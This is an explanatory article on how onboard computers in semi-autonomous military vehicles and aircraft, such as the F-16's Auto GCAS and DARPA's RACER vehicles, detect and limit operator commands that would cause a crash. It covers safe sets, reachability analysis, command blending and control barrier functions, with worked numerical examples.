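# Shared control of semi-autonomous military vehicles: how onboard computers limit operator inputs that would cause a crash

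## Who steers a semi-autonomous military vehicle

An operator and an onboard computer share control of a semi-autonomous military vehicle. The operator steers from a seat inside or over a radio link. The computer calculates where the vehicle is heading and what lies in the way, and checks each command against that calculation. If a command would cause a crash, the computer may warn the operator, push back through the controls, change the command or replace it. Fighter aircraft, remotely driven ground vehicles and drones all use some form of shared control.

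A well-documented example is a training flight by an Arizona Air National Guard F-16 fighter, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates to 5 May 2016. A student pilot from an allied country was practising combat manoeuvres at up to 8.4 g, or 8.4 times the force of gravity, and lost consciousness. The aircraft fell into a dive from 17,000 feet with its engine in full afterburner. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) puts the dive at 55 degrees nose down and more than 600 knots, while the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. At about 8,700 feet, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that briefly takes over a fighter about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up.

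The student had less than four seconds to live when the recovery began, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command for combat aircraft. The instructor could not tell at first whether the computer or the student had flown it, and this became clear only after landing, from the head-up display recording. But according to *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself, so for a moment he and the computer were both flying the aircraft.

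### From the operator's hand to the actuators

When a driver steers through a purely mechanical linkage of rods and gears, a computer has little opportunity to interfere because the driver's command never exists as a signal that the computer could alter. For this reason, the Auto GCAS developers counted only fighters with digital flight controls as compatible with their system.

A vehicle built by engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a clear example of the chain of control between operator and vehicle. Anderson, Karumanchi and Iagnemma (2012), in *Constraint-Based Planning and Control for Safe, Semi-Autonomous Operation of Vehicles*, fitted a Kawasaki Mule, a small utility vehicle, with actuators, motors that work the steering and brakes. The operator sat elsewhere with a monitor and a gaming steering wheel. A wireless link carried the steering command to a computer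 on the vehicle, which checked it against data from a laser scanner, a satellite receiver and motion sensors, then sent a final command to the actuators. The same link carried back video, vehicle data and a signal that stiffened the operator's steering wheel.

When the pilot sits in a cockpit, this chain has no radio link but is otherwise much the same, with a control, a computer, actuators, and sensors that feed the computer. A command can be altered at several points in the chain.

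An operator's input can be modified at three points. The first is the control itself, where a motor in the wheel or stick can make a dangerous movement harder, which the operator feels. The second is the onboard computer, where a change can go unnoticed because the steering wheel need not move with the wheels on the ground. The third is the actuators, where ordinary car technology such as antilock brakes already modifies the driver's pedal input.

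Running the check on board matters a good deal for a remotely driven vehicle, because an onboard computer can react without waiting for the link to the operator. That link adds latency, a delay in both what the operator sees and when the operator's commands take effect. But the computer can only act through the actuators it has access to. The Aviationist reported in 2016 that Auto GCAS could move the flight controls but had no access to the throttle, so it could not reduce power even when a good recovery called for it.

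### Teleoperation, shared control and autonomy

Teleoperation means driving or flying a vehicle from a distance over a communication link. In pure teleoperation, the operator makes every steering and speed decision. In fully autonomous operation, the operator supplies a destination or task, and software chooses the path, speed and steering. Semi-autonomous operation covers everything between these two. Shared control is a form of semi-autonomous operation in which the operator and an onboard computer both influence the same command, either at the same time or by turns.

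A US Army experiment at Fort Bliss, Texas, in September 2008 compared three ways of dividing control between a soldier and a vehicle's software. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, had 13 soldiers control an unmanned four-wheeled vehicle from a workstation inside a moving armoured vehicle. The first mode was plain teleoperation, and the second combined self-driving with teleoperation. In the third, the soldier shifted a target point on the route and the software worked out how to reach it. The test course had barrels, which the vehicle's laser sensor could detect, and traffic cones, which were too short for it to detect. The vehicle would have driven over the cones on its own, so a soldier had to steer around them in every mode.

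The same team expected self-driving functions to turn the soldier from an active driver into a supervisor, and saw drawbacks as well as benefits in that change. They cited earlier research in which automation changed the operator's duties without removing them, and people had trouble taking back control.

The case for shared control predates this experiment. In *Telematic and Shared Control of Military Land Vehicles*, Digney (2002), who worked at Canada's Defence Research Establishment Suffield, argued that poor communications had held back directly teleoperated vehicles and that more onboard autonomy would reduce traffic over the radio link. But the machine intelligence of the day was not good enough for extreme situations, so he proposed combining onboard autonomy with the better judgement of a remote operator. Onboard software has improved greatly since, but most systems in this field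 still divide the work this way.

Control authority is how much of the final command the operator and the computer each decide at a given moment. In the MIT vehicle, the computer's share was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with the predicted danger. Suppose that share is 0.25, the operator steers 8 degrees left, and the computer calculates 4 degrees right. The vehicle then steers 5 degrees left, which is three quarters of 8 minus one quarter of 4.

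An operator overrides the computer by cancelling or overpowering its intervention. The operator's input has to reach the actuators, so overpowering the controls by hand may not be enough. The MIT steering wheel pushed back with at most 3.1 newton-metres of torque, which an adult can overcome. But once the computer's share of control reached 1, the vehicle followed the computer's steering command whatever angle the operator held the wheel at.

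### The ladder of interventions

Designers can give the computer more or less power over a dangerous command. From the mildest step upwards, it can:

- warn, with a sound or a symbol, and leave the response entirely to the operator;
- resist, by making the wheel or stick harder to move in the dangerous direction;
- blend, by sending the actuators a weighted mix of the operator's command and its own;
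- limit, by passing the command on only up to the largest value that is still safe;
- take over, by setting the operator's command aside for a time and carrying out a manoeuvre of its own;
- refuse, by not carrying out the command at all, as when a drone holds its position although the operator pushes the stick towards a wall.

One vehicle can combine several of these methods. The MIT design made the steering wheel resist the operator and blended the operator's inputs with the computer's on board the vehicle, so that the operator could feel roughly what the computer was doing.

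Warnings cost the least and take no control away from the operator, so any stronger step needs a justification. For fighters, the justification comes from accident records. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015), a dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reviews decades of training and warning systems, including one for the F-16 in the 1990s and one for the F/A-18 in the early 2000s. The rate at which US fighter pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground showed no statistically significant change over 40 years. The warnings may still have helped, since such accidents are rare and a modest improvement might not be statistically detectable. But a warning cannot help a pilot who is unable to hear it, as happened with the student over Arizona.

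### What the crashes cost

According to Suplisson, US forces lost 23 pilots and 29 fighters from 2000 to 2013 in accidents of the kind that Auto GCAS could prevent. The F-16 accounted for 17 of the aircraft and 14 of the pilots, the F/A-18 for ten aircraft and seven pilots, and the F-22 for two of each.

These figures include an accident only if the aircraft was in full working order with its landing gear up, and hit the ground because the pilot was disoriented, had lost track of the situation, was fixed on a target or was physically incapacitated. They leave out fighter types that could not have carried Auto GCAS at the time, so they understate the total number of such losses. However, the team that developed the system also defined this category of preventable accidents, and the system might not have prevented every accident in it.

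Forecasts of the benefit are less certain. In February 2006, a Defense Department working group estimated that automatic protection could save 65 pilots and 100 aircraft, worth $4.8 billion, over the remaining service lives of four fighter types. About two thirds of both totals came from the F-35A, whose accident rate the group had to estimate from older aircraft.

The evidence for ground vehicles is thinner. Anderson and colleagues, citing January 2012 casualty data from the Defense Manpower Data Center, write that vehicle crashes were the leading cause of non-hostile deaths in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US name for the Iraq war. They give no number, and the ranking cannot show how many of the crashes began with a steering or speed command that a computer could have corrected, rather than with a collapsing road or another driver.

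A civilian driver attends mainly to safety and reaching a destination, but a soldier at the wheel must also scan for threats. Alban and colleagues cite research in which drivers who scanned their surroundings bore a heavier mental load than operators who only commanded the vehicle. A remote driver must also cope with a narrow camera view, poor depth perception from a flat picture, a sometimes disorienting viewpoint, and a delayed image. The MIT engineers add that many unmanned ground vehicles of their day failed before completing a single shift. Their source, a 2005 study by Carlson and Murphy, is about how such robots physically fail, judging by its title, so it provides little evidence about driving errors.

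### A human in the loop for what?

People often describe a military robot as having a "human in the loop", meaning that some process cannot go ahead unless a person acts. The phrase is ambiguous because the process may be movement or the use of a weapon, and a vehicle can require a person for one but not the other.

Four ground vehicles took part in an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. All came from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, Campbell and Slayton (2026) describe how one vehicle climbed a hill while the others waited, and stopped halfway up when it detected a possible target. Two more moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket then struck a target about 300 yards away.

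Nobody steered the four autonomous DARPA vehicles that searched for targets at Fort Knox. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the Army's report, the operator set the route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then read the terrain with their own sensors. A person received a cropped image of each detection. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's Jason Gregory on the rule for firing: "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger."

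So a person controlled each engagement, but no one controlled the driving. The F-16 case was nearly the reverse. The pilot normally flies the aircraft, the computer took the controls for a few seconds, and no weapons were involved. Rules about human approval of attacks are therefore very little help in determining who is steering, or whether the driver or the computer prevails when their steering commands conflict.

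### What "onboard AI" covers

The RACER vehicles and the F-16 also differ in their software, although both are called "AI". The F-16's Auto GCAS uses rules and physics, with no machine learning. It projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre over a stored terrain map and starts the manoeuvre at the last moment if that path would cut into the ground or a safety margin above it. The manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, is fixed in advance.

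The MIT vehicle's computer used a physics model to predict how the four-wheeled vehicle would slide and turn. It used optimisation to search for the series of steering commands with the lowest penalty score that kept the vehicle within an obstacle-free corridor. The commands followed from equations that an engineer could write down and check, although they were not fixed beforehand.

RACER adds learned perception, which is software trained on examples to tell passable ground from obstacles. *RACER's Finish Line* (Shortridge, 2026) describes the product as a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural network models (programs whose internal settings come from training data) that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, without satellite positioning or a pre-mapped route. The software slows down and adjusts its path when a scene looks unusual, such as when a vehicle is parked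 awkwardly, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. According to the same report, DARPA adapts a model to new terrain in about a day, while earlier vehicles often needed weeks. These claims come from the developer.

Physics models and neural networks make errors for different reasons, which matters for crash protection. A physics model goes wrong when its map, sensors or assumptions about grip are wrong, and engineers can often work out in advance how large the error may be. A neural network may give a wrong result for ground unlike any in its training data, and engineers find such errors mainly by testing it on a lot of ground. Many designs can use machine-learning software to recognise an obstacle and a physics model to calculate whether the vehicle can still stop in front of it.

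## How the computer predicts that a command will end in a crash

The onboard computer predicts the path the vehicle would take if it carried out the operator's command. It also predicts the path the vehicle would take if the computer then began its escape manoeuvre, a pre-planned action such as full braking or a pull-up. A command is dangerous if it would leave too little room for the escape manoeuvre, even while the vehicle is still well clear of any obstacle.

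### From the vehicle's state to the trigger

The computer first estimates the vehicle's state, which is the set of numbers it needs to predict motion. For a ground vehicle, these include position, heading, speed and steering angle. Predicting an aircraft's motion requires more of them. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* lists 14 inputs for openGCAS, a ground collision avoidance system, including bank angle, vertical speed, wind, weight and air density.

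The computer then looks for hazards in a stored map or with live sensors. Early ground collision systems for aircraft pointed a radar or laser at the terrain. According to the FAA VAIL project, large elevation databases now give a more complete picture of the ground. For each point on a predicted path, openGCAS looks up the highest ground within a circle that widens as the prediction becomes less certain. Stored maps suit aircraft because terrain does not move. A ground vehicle also has to avoid parked trucks, fallen trees and new trenches, so it needs live sensors as well.

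The computer next predicts the path the vehicle would take under the operator's command. It cannot know what the operator will do next, so a designer may have it assume that the operator holds the present command for a second or two. Checking this path for collisions is not enough on its own. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a predicted path can be free of collisions and still end with the vehicle at high speed just short of an obstacle, too late to brake or turn.

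For this reason the computer also predicts the escape manoeuvre. openGCAS constantly calculates three: a wings-level pull-up and a climbing turn to each side. It includes the turns because turning away from a steep hillside may be easier than climbing over it for an aircraft that climbs poorly. Developers build the prediction model from recordings of the manoeuvres in flight tests or simulations, and set some of the recordings aside to check the finished model.

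Last, the computer compares the escape paths with the hazards. In openGCAS, a path fails if it drops below the highest nearby ground plus a safety buffer. The system waits until all three paths have failed and then commands the one that failed last. The buffer still leaves room to fly that path. The system does not trigger if it detects a fault in its own instruments or if the aircraft is landing.

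### The safe set and the stopping distance

The safe set contains every state (a combination of position, speed and heading) from which the vehicle can still avoid a crash. It excludes some states in which the vehicle has not yet hit anything. For example, a vehicle one metre from a wall and driving towards it at high speed can no longer brake or steer in time to avoid it.

Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m ahead and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. That comes to 100/8, or 12.5 m. The margin, h, is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

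h = 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 m

The vehicle is inside the safe set when h is positive, on its boundary when h is zero, and outside it when h is negative. If the operator holds a steady speed, the vehicle reaches the boundary after 0.75 seconds. If the operator accelerates, h shrinks faster because the stopping distance grows while the obstacle gets closer. At 2 m/s², h falls to about 6 m within a tenth of a second, compared with 6.5 m at steady speed.

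A computer that checked only the next second of the operator's path would miss the danger. The path would cover 10 m and end 10 m short of the obstacle. But the vehicle would need 12.5 m to stop from there, so it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking.

This example covers only braking. A driver 10 m from a narrow post might still steer around it, so the complete safe set is larger than the set of states from which braking alone would prevent a crash. A computer that checks a single escape manoeuvre has less to calculate, but it will sometimes intervene when a different manoeuvre would still have worked.

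### Ways of measuring danger

Engineers have used many other measures of danger. Anderson (2013), in *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*, his thesis on the MIT shared-control vehicle, groups the common ones by whether they use time, distance or acceleration. Here is how three measures rate the vehicle in the example and a second vehicle that is twice as fast and twice as far away:

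| Measure | 10 m/s, obstacle 20 m ahead | 20 m/s, obstacle 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision at steady speed | 2 s | 2 s |
| Braking needed to stop in time | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Margin h, with brakes good for 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | −10 m |

Two vehicles can have the same time to collision even though the faster one can no longer stop, because time to collision does not account for braking. The computer can distinguish them by calculating how hard each must brake to avoid the crash, provided that it also has an estimate of how hard each can brake on its current terrain.

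The equivalent measure for steering is the sideways acceleration needed to swerve around the obstacle. Anderson objects that such calculations usually assume a simple curve around a single obstacle. When a vehicle comes up behind another, for example, the computer may calculate that swerving left would take little sideways acceleration. But the vehicle would then have to straighten out in the opposing lane, where it might meet another obstacle. The driver may also be planning to brake or pass on the right.

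A vehicle can also crash without hitting an obstacle, by skidding or rolling over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by the US Army, compared measures of rollover danger for off-road driving. Many path planners limit sideways acceleration or require every tyre to stay on the ground. On rough ground, the tyre rule can exclude safe paths, because a wheel often lifts harmlessly over a rut. A limit on sideways acceleration can still allow a rollover, because hitting a berm at speed may roll a vehicle that is barely turning.

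Another measure is whether the combined force on the vehicle points outside the area between its wheels. If that force lasted, the vehicle would tip over, but a jolt may end before the vehicle tips. Baxter and colleagues therefore chose the energy stability margin, the energy needed to lift the vehicle's centre of mass to the tipping point. It equals mass times gravity times the height the centre of mass must still rise. For their 969 kg Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle, the published dimensions imply a rise of about 26 cm on level ground, or roughly 2,400 joules. Rollover measures don't account for obstacles, so a planner also needs a collision check.

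### Reachability analysis and why it costs so much

Reachability analysis can in principle cover obstacles, skidding and rollover together. The computer starts with an unsafe set made up of the states that count as a crash, and works backwards in time. It adds every state from which the vehicle, whatever it does, will be in the unsafe set a moment later, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the safe set.

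The method also accounts for disturbances such as wind or other vehicles. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between two players. One player controls the vehicle and tries to avoid a crash. The other controls the disturbances and always makes the worst possible move within set limits. A state is safe only if the first player can avoid a crash against that opponent.

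The result is a number for every state, much like h in the stopping example. Its sign shows whether the state is safe, its size shows how much margin is left, and the direction in which it rises fastest shows the best way to escape. One line of algebra gives h in the stopping example, but no such formula exists for most vehicles, so the computer divides the possible states into a grid and calculates the number at each point.

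The grid requires so much computation because each added variable multiplies the number of points by the number of values that variable can take. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used a simple simulated robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and a grid of 101 by 281 by 181 points, or about 5.1 million in all. A fourth variable with 100 possible values would raise the total to about 510 million, and a fifth and sixth of the same size would raise it to more than five trillion.

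The practical limit on ordinary hardware is about six variables, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). Even six may be too many. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a safe set calculated for a six-variable vehicle model. The calculation required a coarse grid and took more than 115 hours, and the controller that relied on the set still crashed before completing a three-lap trial. The model that Baxter and colleagues used to predict rollover has 13 variables.

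The analysis also covers only the obstacles known when it ran. A vehicle that discovers new ones would have to run it again after every sensor update, and even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve.

Researchers have tried to avoid the grid. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling for a simulated chase between 15 rockets. The chase has 45 state variables in total, so a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. No grid solution exists at that size, so nobody can check the result against one.

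Other researchers train a neural network to estimate the safe set. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports tests on a simulated drone with ten state variables. Between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs ended in a collision with the new method, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% with DeepReach, an earlier neural network method. But the new method was more conservative, and among dense obstacles it classified only 79% of the reference safe set as safe. A safety filter, software that changes an operator's command only when the command would take the vehicle out of the safe set, would intervene needlessly in much of the remaining 21%.

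A low average error rate also does not guarantee a correct prediction for a particular state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* explains that a small error near the boundary can turn a negative number into a positive one and so label an unsafe state as safe.

Using a fixed escape manoeuvre avoids most of this computation, because the computer simulates only one path, or a few, from the vehicle's present state. The F-16's Auto GCAS and openGCAS both work this way. Their calculations finish in time, but they treat some safe states as unsafe.

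### When to trigger

If the computer intervenes early, it interrupts operators who were about to brake or turn anyway. These nuisance activations disturb the task and may lead operators to switch the protection off. If the computer waits until the last moment, it can avoid the crash only if every number in the prediction is right.

The stopping example illustrates this dilemma. Suppose the computer intervenes exactly when h reaches zero, 12.5 m from the obstacle. If the ground is looser than expected and the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at 5 m/s. To prevent a crash on the loose ground, the computer would have to intervene 16.7 m away, about 0.4 seconds earlier. On firm ground, that would take control from an operator who still had more than 4 m to spare.

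Delay inside the computer has a similar effect. A computer that checks the vehicle ten times a second may detect that h has reached zero up to a tenth of a second late, and at 10 m/s the vehicle travels a metre in that time.

Borquez measured the effect of this delay in simulation. His robot had to cross an enclosure with four round obstacles, and its steering program deliberately ignored them, so only the safety filter could prevent a collision. He ran 100 trials at each of four update intervals, from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. When the filter triggered at the exact boundary of the safe set, only 5 to 11 of each 100 trials were free of collisions. That number rose to between 67 and 86 when the filter triggered one update earlier, assuming the worst possible steering between updates.

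The robot in these trials had perfect information about its own position and motion, so the failures came from timing alone. A real vehicle would have sensor and model errors as well. The earlier trigger also worked better at the longer intervals, where it left a larger margin. Borquez thinks this margin was bigger than the delay required and made up for other errors.

Designers of aircraft systems put this margin into the buffer above the ground. In openGCAS, the buffer is a couple of hundred feet and covers errors in the aircraft's position, the predicted escape path and the terrain map, plus the height lost while the computers react. The FAA VAIL project considers this acceptable because most pilots would not fly that close to the ground. Fighter pilots often do, so the same buffer would interrupt them far more.

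### When the vehicle model is wrong

A buffer can absorb small errors, but it can't make up for a model that leaves out how the vehicle moves. BAE Systems gave an example in October 2026, when it presented an autonomous version of its Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a heavy tracked carrier for the US Army, with autonomy software from its partner Forterra. In Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026), BAE vice president Bill Sheehy explains that the driver of a wheeled vehicle slows down for a turn, but a heavy tracked vehicle needs power to turn because one track runs backwards to pivot the vehicle. He said the autonomous software had not accounted for this.

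Sheehy was describing a lesson from development, not an accident, and he gave no measurements. But with such an error, the computer could predict that the vehicle would avoid an obstacle by turning with the power reduced, when the real vehicle would turn less than predicted and might hit it. Better sensors would not help, because the computer could have the obstacle's exact position and still predict the vehicle's path incorrectly.

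Baxter and colleagues tested a common vehicle model that treats the ground as a flat plane and the suspension as rigid. In this model, only sideways grip can roll the vehicle over. Their MRZR could take a sideways acceleration of 5.0 m/s², about 0.51 times gravity, before rolling, but the soil at the test site provided enough grip for only about 0.4 times gravity. At a steady speed, the predicted acceleration could therefore never reach the limit, so the rollover protection could not trigger even though it was switched on. Bumps and ruts could still have rolled the vehicle.

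Researchers compared a simpler vehicle model with one that includes the suspension and the ground under each wheel. Across 9,900 simulated runs at 5 to 10 m/s, planning with the more detailed model led to the same number of rollovers or fewer wherever the results clearly differed. In the field, the vehicle made 24 runs with each model at up to 5.5 m/s. With the simpler model, it once slid off its path after a rough ridge and headed for trees, and the safety driver had to take over. There were no failures with the detailed model. One failure in 24 runs is too few to show that the detailed model is better, so the case for it rests mainly on the simulations.

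In both kinds of test, the software chose the steering itself, so it had no operator commands to check. It also had a detailed terrain map made in advance from drone photographs, which a vehicle crossing unfamiliar ground would not have.

### Hazards off the road

On a road, an obstacle is usually something that stands on a flat surface. Off the road, the surface itself can be a hazard, and something that looks like an obstacle may be harmless. A laser scanner measures shape, so tall grass and a rock of the same height can produce similar readings. The computer will stop the operator unnecessarily in tall grass if it treats both as solid, and will eventually let the vehicle hit a rock if it treats both as soft.

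Ditches are hard to detect because they lie below the line of sight. Suppose a sensor 2 m above flat ground faces a ditch 1 m wide that begins 20 m ahead. Its line of sight over the near edge falls only 10 cm across the ditch, so it sees just the top 10 cm of the far wall. At 12.5 m, where the vehicle in the stopping example has to start braking, the sensor sees the top 16 cm, which is not enough to tell whether the ditch is a shallow rut or deep enough for a wheel to drop into.

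Water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor and leave a gap in the data, and a camera image of a muddy pool does not show the pool's depth. Dust can return enough laser light to look like a solid object, or hide a real one. If the software ignores sparse laser returns, the vehicle will stop for fewer dust clouds, but the software may also miss a wire or a thin branch.

Soft ground may not look soft. *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (Naik, 2025) proposes a monitor that uses the wheel load, the wheel's shape and a map of soil strength to estimate how far the wheels will sink. Because soil strength is uncertain, the monitor uses a pessimistic estimate. If the risk of sinking too deep or rolling over is too high, the monitor slows the vehicle, keeps it further from the soft ground or stops it on firmer soil.

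Learned perception helps most where shape alone is ambiguous. A neural network trained on camera images can use colour and texture to tell grass from rock, which is the kind of task the RACER software performs. If the network's output is used only to rank safe routes, an error wastes time. An error is more serious when the output determines which areas count as obstacles, because a dangerous path can look clear, and the physics model, though accurate, will then calculate the stopping distance to the wrong place.

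### A safety filter that uses only a camera

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) goes further and uses a neural network for the whole safety filter. The study, from Seoul National University, used a small wheeled robot that moved among pedestrians. It is civilian research, but a filter that needs only an ordinary camera would also interest designers of cheap military robots.

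The team trained one filter, the student, to copy another, the teacher. The teacher worked only in a photorealistic simulation, where it had the exact positions of the robot, the walls and a walking person. It used equations to find the smallest change that would make each command safe. The student learned to produce the teacher's corrected command from three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command.

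The researchers limited the teacher to obstacles that appeared in those camera frames, because the student could not learn to react to obstacles missing from them. They also gave the teacher an extra margin in case the person changed speed or direction. Most commands in the recordings needed no correction, so the researchers added many altered commands and had the teacher correct those too. This gave the student more examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe commands.

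In simulation, three navigation programs steered the robot without a collision in 53% of runs on average. With the student filter, this rose to 86%, close to the teacher's 91.5%. Without the extra margin, the share of runs in which the student's robot hit the person rose from 10.8% to 15.3%.

The researchers then made 180 runs with the real robot in three places, half with the filter and half without. In total, 39 of the 90 runs without the filter were collision-free, compared with 71 of the 90 runs with it. The filter took about 9 milliseconds per command on the robot's own computer. It also slowed the robot in crowded spots, and the number of runs that ran out of time rose from two to nine.

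The filter prevented many collisions, but the robot still collided in about a fifth of its runs. Navigation software, not a person, gave the commands in these runs. In a separate demonstration, the researchers commanded the robot to keep driving straight ahead at up to 0.75 m/s, as a careless operator might, and the filter braked for people and steered away from walls.

The main limit for military use is how the filter was trained. The team built a digital copy of each place, trained a separate filter on it, and then tested the robot in that same place. The real runs therefore tested the filter with new people but not in new surroundings. A vehicle on operations would need a single filter that works in unfamiliar places, which the researchers leave to future work.

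## How an unsafe command is blocked, corrected or blended

When an operator's command would cause a crash, the computer can blend it with a command of its own, change it only as much as safety requires, or switch to a backup controller, a simple program that carries out an escape manoeuvre. It can also resist the command through the steering wheel or stick.

### Blending the two commands

A blending controller takes in one command from the operator and one from the computer, and sends out their weighted average:

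u = K · u_machine + (1 − K) · u_operator

The result, u, goes to the actuators. K is the computer's share of control. In the MIT vehicle, K rose with the predicted danger, but a designer can also fix it in advance.

In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020) blended the operator's and computer's commands with fixed, equal weights of 0.5. They tested this on a ground robot in a simulated disaster site about 24 metres square. The computer used laser scanner readings to find gaps between obstacles and steered towards one. Operators finished sooner and drove more safely than with plain teleoperation. The researchers preferred blending because it does not cut off the operator's command. But with a fixed half share, the computer can't stop the robot by itself. If the operator commands 1 m/s towards a wall and the computer commands zero,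 the robot keeps moving at 0.5 m/s.

Blending can also combine two safe commands into one that causes a crash. Suppose an obstacle is directly ahead, and the operator steers 10° right to avoid it while the computer steers 10° left. If the two commands are weighted equally (K = 0.5), they average to zero and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

Averaging the operator's and the computer's steering angles can cause a crash, even if both are safe, when the safe angles form two separate ranges with unsafe angles between them. If every angle from 5° to 15° right were safe, and the operator and the computer both chose from that range, any average of their choices would be safe too. Mathematicians call such a set convex. An obstacle that the vehicle can pass on either side makes the set of safe angles non-convex.

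Changing K does not remove the problem. If the vehicle needs at least 5° of steering in either direction to clear the obstacle, every K between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to a crash. A controller that raises K smoothly from 0 to 1 as the obstacle gets closer has to pass through that range.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, studied this problem with a remotely controlled robot arm. They lowered K when the operator and the computer disagreed, which makes a dangerous compromise less likely. Because this also gives the operator more authority when the operator is wrong, they added a safety check after the blend. The computer averages the two target positions for the arm's hand, then looks for joint angles that bring the hand close to that average while keeping the whole arm at least a set distance from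 obstacles.

The team compared this program, which they called BarrierIK, with one that ignored obstacles and one that treated closeness to an obstacle as a penalty to be weighed against following the target closely. In simulated runs without an operator, BarrierIK spent less time in contact with obstacles than the penalty program, and its contacts were shallower. In a scene with a narrow shelf, where the target path was designed to clip the edges, BarrierIK still averaged 16.8 collisions per run, compared with 19.3 for the penalty program and 44.1 for the program that ignored obstacles. The remaining contacts came from moving in discrete steps and from approximations in the calculation.

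Ten people then used virtual reality controllers to move three cubes into a basket among obstacles, trying each program with and without blending. Blending tended to increase collisions with the two simpler programs. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the blended versions, but it had even fewer without blending. The check, rather than the blending, therefore seems to have provided the safety benefit.

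According to the paper's abstract, participants felt safer and trusted the system more when blending and BarrierIK were used together. However, the study had only ten participants, and none of the pairwise differences in the combined ratings was statistically significant. One group preferred no assistance, and another preferred blending with BarrierIK.

One form of blending avoids the problem of the two ranges by always setting the computer's command to zero speed. The formula becomes u = (1 − K) · u_operator, so the computer can slow the vehicle but can't steer it. Zhang and Khurshid (2019), in *Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, tested this on a simulated drone, with K equal to the risk of a collision. The risk was 1 for any object that the drone could no longer avoid by braking, and fell evenly to 0 over a distance that grew with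 speed. At 5 m/s that distance was 5.3 m, so an object halfway along it halved the commanded speed.

Their simplest version slowed the drone in every direction, even when the operator was flying away from the wall. They fixed this by scaling movement towards the nearest hazard separately from movement across it. After a study with 15 people, they concluded that a well-designed version could guarantee collision-free flight without slowing the task. But their simulated drone could brake at 35 m/s², almost nine times as hard as the ground vehicle in the stopping example, and a heavy vehicle takes much longer to stop when commanded to.

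### The smallest correction

A filter can also start from the operator's command alone and look for the nearest safe command. An operator who steers 10° right around an obstacle keeps that command, because it is already safe and the filter has no second command to average it with.

The usual tool for this is a control barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The margin h in the stopping example is one. The filter limits how fast this number may shrink:

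rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

The designer chooses α. If α is 1 per second, a 7.5 m margin may shrink at up to 7.5 m/s, and a 1 m margin at up to 1 m/s. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so the vehicle stays in the safe set.

To apply the rule, the computer has to turn it into a limit on acceleration. The margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The distance to the obstacle shrinks at the rate v. If the operator requests an acceleration u, the stopping distance grows at the rate v · u/a. The margin therefore changes at the rate −v − v · u/a, and the rule becomes:

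−v − v · u/a ≥ −α · h

Solving for u gives the largest acceleration that the filter can pass on:

u ≤ a · (α · h/v − 1)

In the example, the vehicle drives at 10 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s², and is 20 m from the obstacle, which leaves a margin of 7.5 m. At α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 4 × (0.75 − 1), or −1 m/s². The operator requests +2 m/s², so the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. With a margin of 20 m, the limit would be +4 m/s² and the same request would pass unchanged.

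The table shows what the filter sends at 10 m/s when the operator requests +2 m/s²:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Sent at α = 1 per second | Sent at α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | 20 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −1 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2.5 m | −3 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

A larger α gives the operator more freedom at a distance, but the braking has to build up faster. With a margin of zero, both settings require the vehicle's full braking.

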